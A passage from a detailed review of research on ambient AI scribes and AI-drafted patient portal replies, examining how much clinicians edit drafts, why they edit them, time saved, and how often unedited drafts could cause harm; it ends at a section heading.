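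This is close to the UC Davis result, in which three-quarters of notes had less than 22% of their words changed. The agreement is mildly reassuring about both methods. But clinicians who overlooked an error would also have said the note needed no editing. Clinicians also rated fewer than 2% of the notes, and those may not be typical.

### Drafts that never reach the record

All these figures cover only drafts that clinicians used, so they leave out cases where a doctor abandoned the draft and wrote the note from scratch.

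Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, studied 1,868 physicians in a large academic health network that introduced Abridge's scribe in stages. When physicians accepted drafted text, they left an average of 83% of it unaltered. The economists take this as a sign of "a high degree of trust in the tool". But physicians kept only 29% of the AI-generated notes. If kept and abandoned drafts were about the same length, less than a quarter of all the drafted text (83% of 29%) reached a patient's record unaltered.

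The 29% estimate may be too low. The paper describes it as a share of recorded sessions, but its summary table averages monthly figures across physicians, apparently including months when a physician didn't use the scribe. Physicians could also copy individual sections into the record by hand, and the paper doesn't explain whether those count as kept. Even so, the 83% probably describes the better drafts, because physicians had already rejected many of the others.

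The 83% is also lower than the UC Davis median, which corresponds to 91% retained, but this may only be because the 83% is an average. A few heavily rewritten notes pull down an average but barely affect a median.

### Light and heavy editors at UC Irvine

Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, found much heavier cutting at UC Irvine. They compared 71,173 drafted sections by 241 clinicians with the final versions, counting only words and phrases from a dictionary that pairs everyday health terms with clinical ones. The number of everyday terms fell by 28.1% from draft to final note, and the number of clinical terms by 29.1%. Because these proportions are so close, clinicians seem to have mostly shortened the notes rather than swapped one kind of term for the other.

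A minority did a lot of the cutting. The researchers used a clustering program to sort 207 clinicians into three groups:

| Group | Clinicians | Average net change in everyday terms | Sections with no change in terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 | −16.5 | 5.5% |
| Heavy editors | 28 | −133.2 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | About 0 | 100% |

Editing ranged from four clinicians who changed no listed terms in any section to 28 who seem to have restructured nearly everything. The program sorted clinicians into three groups because the researchers had set that number in advance, so the number of groups isn't a finding. The groups did not differ significantly by specialty, which suggests that personal habit matters a lot. A hospital-wide average would hide the four minimal editors, whose notes someone should check.

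How editing is measured also affects which part of a note appears to need the most work. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) summarize their earlier quantitative study at UC Irvine, *From conversation to chart*. Clinicians in that study edited most notes before signing, changed the assessment and plan most intensively, and left the final notes modestly shorter. By Cho and colleagues' count, clinicians removed more everyday terms from the history than from the assessment and plan (19 versus 13 per note), but added more clinical terms to the assessment and plan (9 versus 5). A vendor deciding which section to improve would therefore choose the history or the assessment and plan depending on whether it measured deletions or additions.

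Editing can also make notes longer. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors used a scribe for 248 patients. The typical draft had 168 words, and doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. The paper's totals for words drafted, added and deleted don't add up to its total for the final notes, so these figures are approximate. But the contrast with Irvine is large enough to suggest that some scribes produce too much text for their users and others too little, a difference that would be hidden if studies reported only the percentage of text changed.

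### How long editing takes

A clinician may spend several minutes reading a draft and then change one word, or quickly delete whole paragraphs. Time is therefore a useful second measure, but few studies isolate editing time. The review by O'Kane and colleagues cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

The largest set of real editing times comes from 14 emergency departments in Virginia. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) compared notes that the same clinicians wrote with and without a scribe. They measured active editing time, from when a clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the note after the initial draft to the signature. They excluded periods of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity.

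Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without the scribe, it made almost no difference to editing time. Editing took a median of 0.17 minutes longer with the scribe (95% confidence interval, 1.00 minute shorter to 1.55 minutes longer). But clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with it, or about 120 words.

The scribe may still have saved time overall. For notes written without a scribe, the measure leaves out the time a clinician spent typing or dictating the first version, which is the work the scribe is supposed to replace. It also misses some of the checking, because it doesn't count the time a doctor spends reading the draft before starting to edit. Typing less in the same editing time would fit with more careful reading, but Kashiouris and colleagues did not assess whether the notes were accurate.

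The Hawaiian figures give a rough idea of how closely clinicians could have read their notes. Among clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes, the average note during the pilot had 6,121 characters, or about 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. These clinicians spent an average of 5.6 minutes in notes per appointment, so reading the whole note would have left less than two minutes for everything else. They may not have needed to read it all, because progress notes often include medication lists and other text that comes straight from the record. Even so, it is hard to check a long note carefully and still save much time.

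### Time saved overall

Scribes save some time on documentation, but less than clinicians tend to believe. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial at UCLA in which 238 physicians in 14 specialties got one of two scribes or neither for two months. Compared with the control group, time spent in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, though the smaller drop could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so they may have saved more time per recorded visit.

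*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who got access to an AI scribe at five academic centers with 6,772 who didn't. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, access was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. If appointments last half an hour, that is one minute less documentation per visit. The reduction was about 27 minutes among clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. At four of the five centers, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, so those who expected to benefit may be overrepresented.

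In Hawaii, frequent users spent 21% less time in notes per appointment than before the pilot. That larger figure is weaker evidence because the pilot had no comparison group and the figure covers only the people who used the tool most. Self-reports from all participants were even more favorable. The share who reported eight or more hours a week of record work outside clinic fell from 32% to 8%. But the logs for frequent users showed a statistically insignificant reduction of less than four minutes a day outside working hours.

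The time clinicians spend checking a draft reduces the time it saves them. Clinicians who stop checking will save more time than those who continue, so a hospital can't treat growing time savings as proof that the product is improving.

### Does editing fall with experience?

There is little evidence on whether doctors edit less as they get used to a scribe, though it would be natural if they did. The UC Davis pilot lasted two months and the Hawaii pilot lasted three. Aslim and colleagues had data from May 2024 to November 2025, but their results are hard to reconcile.

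The study's graphs show physicians accepting about 80% to 85% of the drafted text as soon as they get access, with little change afterward. But its statistical model, which compares each physician's later months with the first, estimates that acceptance rises by 4.0 percentage points after two to five months and by 10.8 points after six to twelve. For primary care physicians, the estimated rise is 30.5 points, which can't be a rise from 80% because acceptance would exceed 100%.

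The graphs show the months before access as zero, and the model's baseline probably also includes zeros for months when the physician wasn't using the scribe. If so, part of the apparent rise comes from physicians starting to use the tool. The safest reading is that acceptance began high, stayed high, and may have risen somewhat.

Aslim and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects better drafts, as physicians learn to work with the scribe. Recordings became about three minutes longer per note after six to twelve months, which gave the model more material. The interviews at UC Irvine make this explanation more plausible, because some clinicians there described going through the plan problem by problem at the end of the visit so that they would have less to fix afterwards.

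The economists also mention that the mix of physicians and visits may have changed. A doctor who learns to turn the scribe off for complicated visits will edit less, even if the scribe never improves. The Irvine clinicians sometimes used the scribe only for sections they considered reliable, which would also reduce editing.

Software updates could also improve drafts. Abridge's models don't learn automatically from physicians' edits, but the company tests and releases new versions. Aslim and colleagues adjusted for calendar month, which should remove much of the effect of an update that reached all physicians at once. An update that helped some specialties more than others could still affect the results.

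None of this rules out less careful review. Physicians who have signed hundreds of good drafts may start to skim, which would raise their acceptance rate just as better drafts would. The paper describes "deepening reliance" but doesn't test whether that reliance was justified.

Suppose a clinic's drafts contain 20 errors per 100 notes in the first month, and doctors correct 16 of them. A year later, the doctors are correcting only eight:

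| | Errors in 100 drafts | Errors corrected | Errors left in signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| A year later, better drafts | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| A year later, weaker checking | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The number of corrections halves in both cases, so a vendor's edit figures would look the same. If the drafts get better, the doctors still catch 80% of the errors, and the signed notes contain fewer errors. If the doctors check less carefully, they catch only 40%, and three times as many errors reach the record as in the first month.

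Doctors could also skip some editing without harming patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes that an AI system had written after simulated consultations. They often edited the notes, in many cases to shorten them. Independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans after the edits. If these are the edits that experienced users stop making, the decline in editing only saves them work. But an average quality score could easily fail to reflect a rare but important correction, such as one to a dose.

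To tell whether drafts have improved or clinicians are checking them less carefully, a hospital would have to compare both the draft and the signed note with the recording, for a sample of new and experienced users. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps its recordings and transcripts for 30 days, so it could do this for recent notes. It would need more than 200 drafts, because at the UC Davis rate of 5.3%, only about 11 of 200 would contain a serious error, too few to measure a change in how many of these errors doctors catch.

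## What do clinicians change in drafted notes, and why?

Most edits to drafted notes involve clinical content, such as a test, a symptom or a dose. Some correct errors. Others add information that nobody said aloud, supply details that an insurer requires, or soften a statement that could count against the clinician in a lawsuit. A few edits probably make the note worse.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from UC Irvine, where clinicians began piloting two commercial AI scribes in late 2023. These studies use overlapping sets of notes, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between studies from separate hospitals.

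### Five kinds of edit

Guo and colleagues did a content analysis of 200 edited notes from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They grouped nearby word changes into 713 edits, each covering the whole sentences that the clinician had altered. Eight doctoral students labeled each edit with every code that applied from a set of 11.

Of the 713 edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or lab orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses. Only 7.2% swapped everyday words for clinical ones or the reverse, 4.1% changed how certain a statement was, and 3.1% changed the warmth or politeness of the wording.

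These figures may overstate how much editing concerns clinical facts. None of the 11 codes covers shortening or rearranging, so the coders presumably counted the deletion of a redundant sentence about a blood test as an edit to "tests". One of the coding examples is the deletion of "EEG not done" (an EEG records the brain's electrical activity), which could correct an error or simply shorten the note. The coders also agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.568 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The gap between clinical content and wording is probably too large for the coding to explain, but different coders could easily have put diagnoses ahead of medications.

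Guo and colleagues then sorted the edits into five broader types:

| Type of edit | Draft | Final note |
|---|---|---|
| Revise a factual detail | Keppra, "one pump" twice a day | Keppra, 500 mg twice a day |
| Add specialty detail | "epilepsy" | "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Change the certainty | "due to" | "likely due to" |
| Replace conversational wording | "she's doing okay" | "patient reports stable condition" |
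| Reorganize or shorten | One long paragraph | A bulleted list |

The Keppra edit looks like a correction, since doses of the epilepsy drug aren't measured in pumps. Other edits are harder to judge, such as one clinician's change from a hospitalization to an emergency department visit. The scribe may have misheard, or the patient may have said "hospitalized" and the clinician may have known from the chart that this was wrong. The researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the draft or the edit was right.

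Adding specialty detail can take only a few words. For example, "refractory focal epilepsy" means that the seizures start in one part of the brain and drugs haven't controlled them, which matters a lot to a neurologist choosing the next treatment. It can also require rewriting most of a section, as when a hand surgeon replaced a general description of symptoms with findings for each finger, including touch-test scores, and added a plan to operate on two fingers.

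Some edits in the other categories also change the meaning. One clinician replaced "a disintegrating disc" with "a bulging disc", which Guo and colleagues give as an example of replacing a lay description with a medical one. But the two phrases describe different problems, so the edit either fixed an error or introduced one. Another clinician removed a patient's belief that her symptoms came from her thyroid condition. The note became more factual, but the next doctor won't learn from it what the patient thinks is wrong.

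The two vendors' drafts needed broadly similar edits. Medications came up in 32.2% of edits to Vendor A's drafts and 22.1% of edits to Vendor B's, and diagnoses in 29.8% and 21.8%. These differences aren't good evidence that Vendor A is worse at medications or diagnoses, because the two samples contained different kinds of notes. About 70% of Vendor A's notes came from family medicine, internal medicine and rheumatology, while Vendor B's included many more from orthopedics and geriatrics. Vendor A's sample also contained nearly twice as many assessment and plan sections, where most decisions about drugs and diagnoses appear.

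### Clinicians' reasons for editing

Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at UC Irvine in early 2026, half in primary care and half in other specialties. The interviewers showed them examples of edits and asked what would motivate each one.

| Reason for editing | Primary care (of 15) | Other specialties (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the record accurate | 11 | 6 |
| Add specialty detail and missing information | 12 | 13 |
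| Meet billing, legal and evidence standards | 12 | 13 |
| Make the note professional and quick to read | 13 | 13 |

Accuracy was the least common reason, mentioned by only six of the 15 specialists. But the table counts only the people who raised each reason, so it doesn't show how often they edit for it or how much they care about it. Showing people an example of each kind of edit also makes them more likely to mention all of them. The sample leaned toward committed users, since all 30 used Abridge's scribe and most qualified for an interview because they had used it in more than 50 visits. Two interviewees also appear to have co-written the study.

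Some of the inaccuracies clinicians described were serious. One draft attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the draft included that conversation. A specialist prescribed a drug for overactive bladder, but the draft linked it to recurrent urinary infections, which made the prescription look like a mistake.

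Specialists complained more about overly generic drafts. One said the draft "sounded like an internal medicine doctor". Rheumatologists had to add whether a patient's disease activity was low, moderate or high. Clinicians also added negative answers, such as when a patient denied a symptom the clinician had asked about. Leaving out a denial can matter because the next reader can't tell whether the patient lacked the symptom or nobody asked.

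Clinicians also add details for billing and hospital performance measures. A neurosurgeon explained that insurers may not approve an operation unless the note documents a certain number of weeks of physical therapy or other conservative treatment. Other clinicians recorded options discussed but not chosen, because time spent discussing them counts toward the bill. One specialist documented how ill patients were so that the hospital's expected death rate, the benchmark for its actual death rate, would be high enough.

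These details can be true and useful even if they are written down for billing. But billing can also require more than was said during the visit. Oncology clinicians said the consent discussion has to be much more detailed in the note than it naturally is in conversation. If a clinician lists a risk that nobody mentioned, the edited note is a less accurate record of the visit than the draft. The interviews don't show whether this happens.

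### How "possibly" becomes a diagnosis

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that diabetes may be causing her numb feet and orders blood tests to look for other causes. In the note's assessment, the model shortens this to "neuropathy due to diabetes". The next doctor to read the note may see no reason to follow up the blood tests.

The Irvine clinicians described several ways that drafts overstate the certainty of a diagnosis. Sometimes the model drops the qualifier. One clinician said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive." Sometimes the doctor never states the doubt because it seems obvious. Another clinician found that drafts presented a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. Drafts also turned passing mentions into diagnoses, including old conditions that had come up only as history.

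Clinicians put uncertainty back into drafted notes partly because the diagnosis is still uncertain. Early in an investigation, the note should separate what the doctor knows from what the doctor suspects. In the content analysis, one drafted plan was to "definitively rule out or confirm" atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The clinician changed it to monitoring a patient with no confirmed diagnosis of the condition.

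Clinicians also hedge to protect themselves. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the patient turned out to have it. The hedge may be an honest estimate, but if the doctor has good grounds for ruling lupus out, it makes the note vaguer, and patients who read it may worry about a disease they don't have.

Some interviewees wanted drafts to hedge by default. That would save them some edits but create others, because calling a confirmed diagnosis "likely" is also wrong. A scribe needs to preserve the doctor's level of certainty, and it can't do that reliably when the doctor doesn't state it.

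### Do edits make notes more cautious overall?

Zhou and colleagues searched for 536 hedging terms, such as "likely" and "maybe", in the passages that clinicians had reworded across 62,811 pairs of drafted and final sections. Clinicians added hedging where there had been none in 4,803 sections (7.6%) and removed all of it from 3,135 (5.0%).

They also scored the direction of each change. Adding a word expressing doubt or removing one expressing certainty raised a section's score by one, and the opposite changes lowered it by one. By this measure, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. The average score among sections with any such edit was +0.23, or about one net change toward doubt for every four sections.

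This is weaker evidence of a shift toward caution than it appears. The reworded passages contained 49% more hedging terms, but they were also about 43% longer, so the rate rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 terms per 100 words. Clinicians added more hedges mostly because they added more words. The list also includes 386 terms that express doubt and only 46 that express certainty, so almost any added text would tend to raise the score.

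The most frequent single swap, "likely" to "possibly", is better evidence. Clinicians made it 71 times, while the reverse was not among the ten most common swaps and so occurred at most 19 times. The scoring presumably misses this change because both words count equally as expressions of doubt. But 71 swaps in more than 60,000 sections is very few, and the second most common swap, "or" to "if", usually has nothing to do with how sure a doctor is.

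Edits to both vendors' drafts leaned toward doubt, with average scores of +0.20 for Vendor A and +0.34 for Vendor B. Vendor B's drafts may sound more confident, or its users may work in specialties where clinicians hedge more. Zhou and colleagues did not adjust the vendor comparison for specialty, and average scores ranged from +0.49 in dermatology to −0.26 in endocrinology among the 15 specialties reported.

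Interviews and individual examples show that drafts sometimes overstate a diagnosis. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens, and counting words can't provide one without the recordings.

### Everyday words and clinical terms

Twenty-six of the 30 interviewees edited drafts to make them more professional or easier to review. One gave the example of asking a patient about "black stool" but wanting the note to use the medical term and read "patient denies melena". This sort of translation seems to be a small part of the editing.

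Cho and colleagues searched their 71,173 pairs of sections for cases where clinicians deleted an everyday term and added its dictionary equivalent in the same section. They found 7,576 such swaps, in 5.8% of sections. These made up only about 1% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. The assessment and plan accounted for 59.3% of the swaps but about a third of the sections, perhaps because doctors phrase diagnoses and treatments more formally than a patient's story.

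The method can overcount or undercount swaps. The program counts a swap if a clinician deletes "therapy" in one sentence and writes "treatment" in an unrelated one. It misses a swap if the clinician changes "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" when the draft already uses "hypertension" elsewhere. The most common pairs were also not very medical. "Therapy" became "treatment" in 99 sections and "medication" became "drug" in 96, while "high blood pressure" became "hypertension" in only 10. In 11 sections, "flu shot" became "vaccine", which gives the reader less information.

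Even if the true figure were several times higher, most deletions of everyday terms would not be translations, so improving only the scribe's vocabulary would save clinicians little work. All the notes in this study came from Abridge's scribe, so the study can't compare vendors.

### Edits that add stigmatizing language

When clinicians at UC Irvine edited drafts, they added more stigmatizing terms than they removed. Stigmatizing language marks a patient as less deserving of good care. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (2022) describes three forms: labeling patients ("substance abuser"), blaming them for their illness ("noncompliant"), and presenting them as dangerous ("combative").

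Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 pairs of draft and final note sections for 251 terms that earlier research had listed as potentially stigmatizing. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of draft sections and 24.0% of final sections. Clinicians added listed terms to 4,074 sections that had none and removed every listed term from 2,371. Across all sections, they added 7,253 mentions of these terms and removed 4,014.

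Many of these mentions are harmless, because the program counted the words regardless of context. The most common term in both versions was "control", as in "good blood pressure control". The list also includes "failure", so the program counted "heart failure". Clinicians added "morbid obesity" 100 times and removed it 10 times, but the term is also a formal diagnosis they may need to record for billing.

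Two words, "states" and "apparently", account for about three-quarters of the net increase. "The patient states" is a stock phrase in medical notes, and some clinicians may add it while making a draft sound less conversational. It can also suggest that the writer doesn't believe the patient. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (2024), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which physicians' notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds than notes about white patients of containing stigmatizing language and wording that casts doubt on the patient's account. "Apparently" is also ambiguous. "He apparently takes his tablets" sounds skeptical, while "she was apparently treated elsewhere" may only mean that the records haven't arrived.

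Some additions are harder to excuse. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, though "declined" would often do. They also added "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian" 11 times. "Poor historian" means a patient who gives an unclear account of their illness, and doctors rarely say it in front of the patient, so a scribe has few chances to pick it up. Clinicians also removed 13 uses of "drunk", which may have been the patient's own word.

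Clinicians sometimes make a fairly neutral draft more judgmental. Zhou and colleagues can't show how often, since that would require reading the terms in context. They also did not compare patients by race, sex or insurance, so it is unclear whether these edits are more common in notes about some groups.

### Sorting edits by purpose

The same number of changed words can have very different implications for the draft:

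| Purpose of the edit | Example | Was the draft at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Remove a spouse's transplant from the patient's history | Yes |
| Restore an omission | Add a symptom that the patient denied aloud | Yes |
| Add what the recording lacked | Describe a lump that the doctor felt but didn't mention | No |
| Satisfy an insurer | Spell out the weeks of physical therapy | Only if somebody mentioned them |
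| Suit a preference | Turn a paragraph into bullets | No |
| Express a judgment of the patient | Add "poor historian" | No |

The number of edits therefore doesn't measure the quality of the drafts. A high number doesn't show careful review either, since a doctor might make 15 changes for billing and style and still overlook a wrong dose.

Clinicians often seem to add information that the draft could not have contained. In *Actionable Feedback*, researchers from Abridge and two universities studied edited assessment and plan sections from 30,000 visits. They asked whether each edit changed clinical content, whether the model's input supported the change, and whether the edit reflected a general need or one clinician's preference. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one clinical change that the input did not support.

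A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers confirmed 80% of the 20 flagged notes they reviewed, which gives the estimate of 45.6%. Because the review was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to a half. It could also be higher, because nobody seems to have checked the unflagged notes for unsupported edits. The finding is convenient for Abridge, since it means that many edits aren't its product's fault, but it fits what the Irvine clinicians described. An unsupported edit isn't necessarily wrong, since the doctor may have had information that the model lacked.

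This matters for vendors that want to train their models on clinicians' edits. If a doctor adds a lab result that the model never received, training on the edited note teaches the model to produce lab results without a source. The researchers tested this with summaries of hospital stays, using three small models and edits that GPT-5.5 simulated from real clinicians' summaries. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays and judged the model that hadn't been trained on the edits more faithful in eight of them. When the researchers removed the unsupported clinical edits before training, the trained model was at least as faithful in nine of the ten.

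The test covered only ten stays, and simulated edits may be tidier than real ones. Sorting edits by purpose is also difficult. For summaries from one of the three models, the software agreed with clinicians 78% of the time on whether the patient's records supported an edit. It agreed with experts only 52% of the time on whether an edit was a personal preference, and the experts were unanimous on 64% of the edits.

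## How often would a drafted reply cause harm if sent unedited?

The best-known estimate is that about 8% of drafted replies could lead to severe harm or death if a clinician sent them unedited. It comes from a 2023 experiment at Mass General Brigham, in which six doctors judged GPT-4's replies to invented cancer patients. There seems to be no comparable figure for a current system answering ordinary portal messages. Later studies of real messages mostly rate quality or count errors, many of which wouldn't hurt anyone.

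### The Mass General Brigham experiment

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), an oncologist wrote a few sample cases and GPT-4 produced 100 more like them. The oncologist then corrected the cases to make them realistic. Each case had a portal message from a cancer patient and a short chart extract with the diagnosis, treatments, medications and last visit. In a separate session, GPT-4 drafted a reply to each message.

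Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages from scratch. Each then got 26 drafts, edited them into replies fit to send, and answered seven questions about each draft. The doctors didn't know who had written the drafts, and in 31% of assessments they guessed that a human had. Two doctors assessed each of 56 drafts and one doctor assessed each of the other 44, which makes 156 assessments of 100 drafts.

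| Doctors' judgment of the unedited draft | Assessments (of 156) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without changes | 91 | 58% |
| Low likelihood of harm | 128 | 82% |
| Any harm would be severe | 11 | 7.1% |
| Any harm would be death | 1 | 0.6% |

The last two rows add up to 12 assessments, or 7.7%. The abstract of the preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), gives the right percentage for severe harm or death but the wrong count, 11 instead of 12. Mass General Brigham's summary gives the figure as 7% and describes these drafts as "deemed unsafe".

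The 7.7% comes from a survey question that asked how bad the harm would be if the unedited draft did cause any. A doctor could answer "severe harm" while thinking the draft very unlikely to hurt anyone, so that answer isn't quite a judgment that the draft was unsafe. The previous question asked how likely the draft was to cause harm, and the doctors rated the likelihood as medium or high in 28 assessments (18%). Chen and colleagues report the two sets of answers separately, so it's unclear in how many of the 12 assessments behind the 7.7% the doctor also thought harm was likely. The figure therefore doesn't mean that one in 13 of these replies would have badly hurt a patient.

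The numbers are also small. The 12 assessments could concern as few as six drafts, because some drafts had two raters. Even if every assessment were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 13%.

### Sound facts, wrong urgency

Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the patient's situation was. False medical facts were a smaller problem. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* attributes the harmful drafts to poor "clinical gestalt", a doctor's overall sense of how sick a patient is.

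Suppose a patient on chemotherapy writes that she has a fever and chills. A doctor should see her that day, because chemotherapy can leave a patient with too few white blood cells to fight an infection. A drafted reply could instead explain that infections are common during treatment, advise rest and fluids, and ask her to call if the fever lasts. That advice would be reasonable for most people with a fever, and someone checking the reply for false statements might not find any.

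A sample case in the preprint shows how this could happen. A 55-year-old man, two weeks into chemotherapy and radiation for lung cancer, writes that he is more tired than usual and having trouble with daily tasks. The draft says that fatigue is common, gives five tips, such as short naps and light exercise, and asks him to report any change. It contains no questions, whereas the sample reply written without a draft begins by asking whether he has other symptoms and which tasks are giving him trouble. The draft may well have been fine, since fatigue is expected with this treatment, but his answers could have changed the advice.

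*Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (2026) found a similar weakness in a language model tested on 80 invented cases, each with a prompt suited to a patient, a general physician or an orthopedic specialist. The model consistently did well on the non-urgent cases. On the dangerous ones, it made the most safety-critical errors with the patient-oriented prompt, particularly by underestimating the urgency. Drafted replies are also written for patients, so they could have the same weakness, although this test didn't include any.

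### Doctors' replies with and without a draft

The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, while GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 before editing and 160 after. Physicians who hadn't taken part in the experiment labeled every reply for ten kinds of content, such as education or an instruction to come in. The edited replies were statistically indistinguishable from the drafts in their overall mix of content, but clearly different from the replies the oncologists had written from scratch.

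Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts contained more education, self-care advice and contingency plans (what to do if a symptom gets worse). They were less likely to include an instruction to come in or a promise that the doctor would do something, such as order a test.

The doctors corrected some of this. They often added "to come in" and cut phrases like "it is important", and they edited most heavily when they considered a draft harmful. But their edited replies still promised fewer direct actions than the replies they had written from scratch. The edited replies may also have recommended urgent care less often. Some messages had been answered by two doctors, so the researchers ran the comparison twice, once with each doctor's reply, and this difference was statistically significant in only one of the comparisons.

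Chen and colleagues suspect automation bias and anchoring, in which a first answer pulls a person's judgment toward it. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. A doctor has little reason to delete decent patient education from a draft, and keeping it doesn't mean the doctor has adopted the model's judgment. The missing actions are more worrying, because a doctor who wanted a blood test could have promised one in a sentence. Nobody rated whether patients would have been better off with the edited replies or the shorter ones.

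Drafts also made the doctors' replies more consistent. The table below shows how closely two doctors agreed on what to include when answering the same message, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement).

| Content of the reply | Written from scratch | Edited from a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive education | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| Contingency plan | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Self-care advice | 0.31 | 0.69 |
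| Come in, not urgently | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Come in urgently | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Average of all categories | 0.10 | 0.52 |

Much of the improvement in agreement probably comes from two doctors keeping the same paragraphs of the same draft. Doctors agreed with each other less about whether the patient needed urgent care when they had a draft than when they didn't. That drop could be noise, since only 56 messages went to two doctors. Still, there is no sign that drafts made doctors agree more about urgency, and most of the harmful drafts got urgency wrong.

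### Errors in replies to real messages

Ohio State tried Epic's drafting tool, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, in primary care from September 2023 to April 2024. Staff chose a varied set of real messages and revised the prompts over several rounds. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), two primary care physicians judged 201 of the resulting drafts against a standard framework for good medical communication. They found only strengths in 26% of the drafts, only faults in 27% and both in 46%.

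Many of the faults would have annoyed patients more than endangered them. The most common problem with the information in a draft was that it didn't address what the patient wanted to know. In 21 drafts (about 10%), at least one reviewer judged the information wrong. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft contained information relevant to donating blood. Another asked for a specific blood test, and the drafted reply was yes, though the doctor needed to ask more questions first.

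The reviewers didn't rate harm, and they saw only the messages and drafts, not the patients' charts. They couldn't have noticed, for example, that a suggested drug had already caused a patient problems, so the 10% probably leaves out some errors. They would still have used at least part of about half the drafts. But of the six physicians in the pilot itself, two dropped out early and the other four voted against adopting the tool, partly because checking and editing the drafts added to their mental load.

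Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford (2025) examined newer drafts, which Epic's tool had produced for real patients between October 2024 and January 2025. They report in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* that a physician reviewed 100 of these drafts and found at least one error in 57. Fifty-four drafts had a fault in the clinical reasoning.

That 57% is higher than the normal error rate because the researchers were testing an automated error checker and took half the sample from drafts it had flagged. The basic version of the checker flagged only 22% of the larger set of 1,570 drafts. If all 50 flagged drafts in the sample contained errors, the other seven drafts with errors were among the 50 unflagged ones, a rate of 14%. In a typical batch of 100 drafts, all 22 flagged ones and about 11 of the 78 unflagged ones would then contain errors,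 or roughly 33 in total. The checker presumably flagged some good drafts too, so the rate by this physician's standard was probably between 33% and 57%.

Even with an error rate that high, unedited drafts might cause very little serious harm. The Stanford list of errors included unclear wording and mistakes about how the clinic works, and the physician did not grade how serious each error was.

The most recent comparison of real drafts is the Mayo Clinic study described earlier, in which clinicians rated drafts from the clinic's own two systems much higher than Epic's. Reviewers still noticed mistakes in the higher-rated drafts. All three systems advised one prostate cancer patient to repeat his PSA blood test every six months, which was wrong for his situation. One Gemini draft included a medication that wasn't in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a PSA test.

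Cao and colleagues did not count errors systematically, so they can't say which system was safest. The clinic's own systems had a smaller lead in correctness than in completeness and empathy. Epic's drafts sometimes avoided a definite answer, which made them less useful but may have prevented some bad advice. A system that searches the whole record can write a more specific reply, and patients may find a specific mistake more convincing than a vague reply.

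Few other studies rate the harm of drafts directly, and their results vary. Hu and colleagues summarize one in which five urologists judged GPT-3.5's answers to 100 real patient messages (Scott and colleagues, 2024). The urologists found minimal harm but considered only 47% of the answers acceptable. In another, pediatricians reviewed GPT-4's replies to messages from teenagers' portal accounts, which parents sometimes use (Tse and colleagues, 2025). In fewer than 1% of cases, the model disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for, which could do a lot of damage in a family even if the reply was medically correct.

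Newer models still give some unsafe answers to cancer patients' questions. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (2026) evaluates four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. HK Chat, a local model, had the highest share of unsafe answers in English (24%), and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest in Traditional Chinese (20%). These were chatbot answers rather than drafts for a clinician, so the percentages don't apply to portal replies.

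### What a harm rating measures

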